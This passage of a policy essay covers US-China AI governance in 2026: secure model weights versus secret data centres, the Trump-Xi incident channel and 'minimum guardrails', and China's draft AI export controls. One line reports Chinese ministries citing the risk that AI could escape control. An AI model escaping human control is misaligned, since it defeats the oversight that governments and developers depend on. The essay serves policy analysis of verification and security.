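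It may help to distinguish between hiding a project and securing its weights. A cap on outgoing data makes weights hard to steal but does not conceal the data centre. A data centre in a bunker or on a submarine is harder to find or inspect, and the agenda mentions banning both kinds of site as a possible international agreement. Governments could ban secret sites and still require strict protection for the weights at known ones.

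Some security measures both protect secrets and hide a project's activity from a rival. The metal shielding in the SL5 draft stops spies from picking up secrets through stray signals, but it also removes clues about what the machines are doing. Protecting researchers' messages keeps training methods from a rival and makes it harder for the rival to tell how close a project is to automating research.

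The harm from this secrecy depends on what else the rival can learn. If inspectors can count the chips and both countries can test the models in sealed hardware, spying adds less information, and strong security is unlikely to cause a dangerous misunderstanding. Without such arrangements, a sudden tightening of security could look like preparation for a breakthrough. The reassurance a rival state gets from spying is not a reason to leave weights exposed to criminals or terrorists.

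### The talks of autumn 2026

The two governments have begun to discuss AI risks but have agreed on very little of what verification would require. Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they proposed a system for warning each other about AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent said he wanted more transparency between the two leading AI powers (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). During the visit, Xi called for safeguards and Donald Trump resisted new curbs (The Business Times, 2026, *‘Under human control’*).

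Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one refers to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. The White House had said the leaders agreed to use "Super Intelligence", Trump's term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

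Bessent gave more details of the plans on 10 November. The two countries would share methods for testing models and alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests could eventually help them agree on which models are too dangerous to spread.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A treaty would need a definition precise enough for inspectors to apply.

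The next day, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). More than a week later, neither government had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

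None of these reported commitments mentions model weights or a shared interest in keeping them from non-state groups. The incident channel could still help keep weights from such groups. If a criminal group stole an American model and rented chips in China to run it, a quick warning through the channel would let the Chinese police look for the group. But Chinese intelligence would also learn from the warning that there was a copy in China. An American company that suspected China of the theft would have even less reason to want the US government to use the channel.

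### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government came closer to addressing weights on 16 October, when it published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover placing models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not API access. This distinction is sensible because running a model abroad usually means sending its weights there. China would also ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

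EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that Chinese ministries said the changes addressed the risk that AI could escape control or "spread improperly". Improper spread could mean spread to terrorists, but it could equally mean spread to American companies. A month later, the United States did the opposite and removed model weights from its own list of controlled technology.

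A joint limit on publishing dangerous weights would be much easier to verify than most other agreements, because anyone can check whether a company has put its model online without inspecting a data centre. Chinese companies publish many of the best open models, so China would give up more than the United States and might want something in return, such as looser chip controls. In July, officials in Beijing were already discussing limits on access to China's best models for their own reasons. Neither country could verify a promise not to steal the other's weights in the same way, because a successful theft may leave no public trace.
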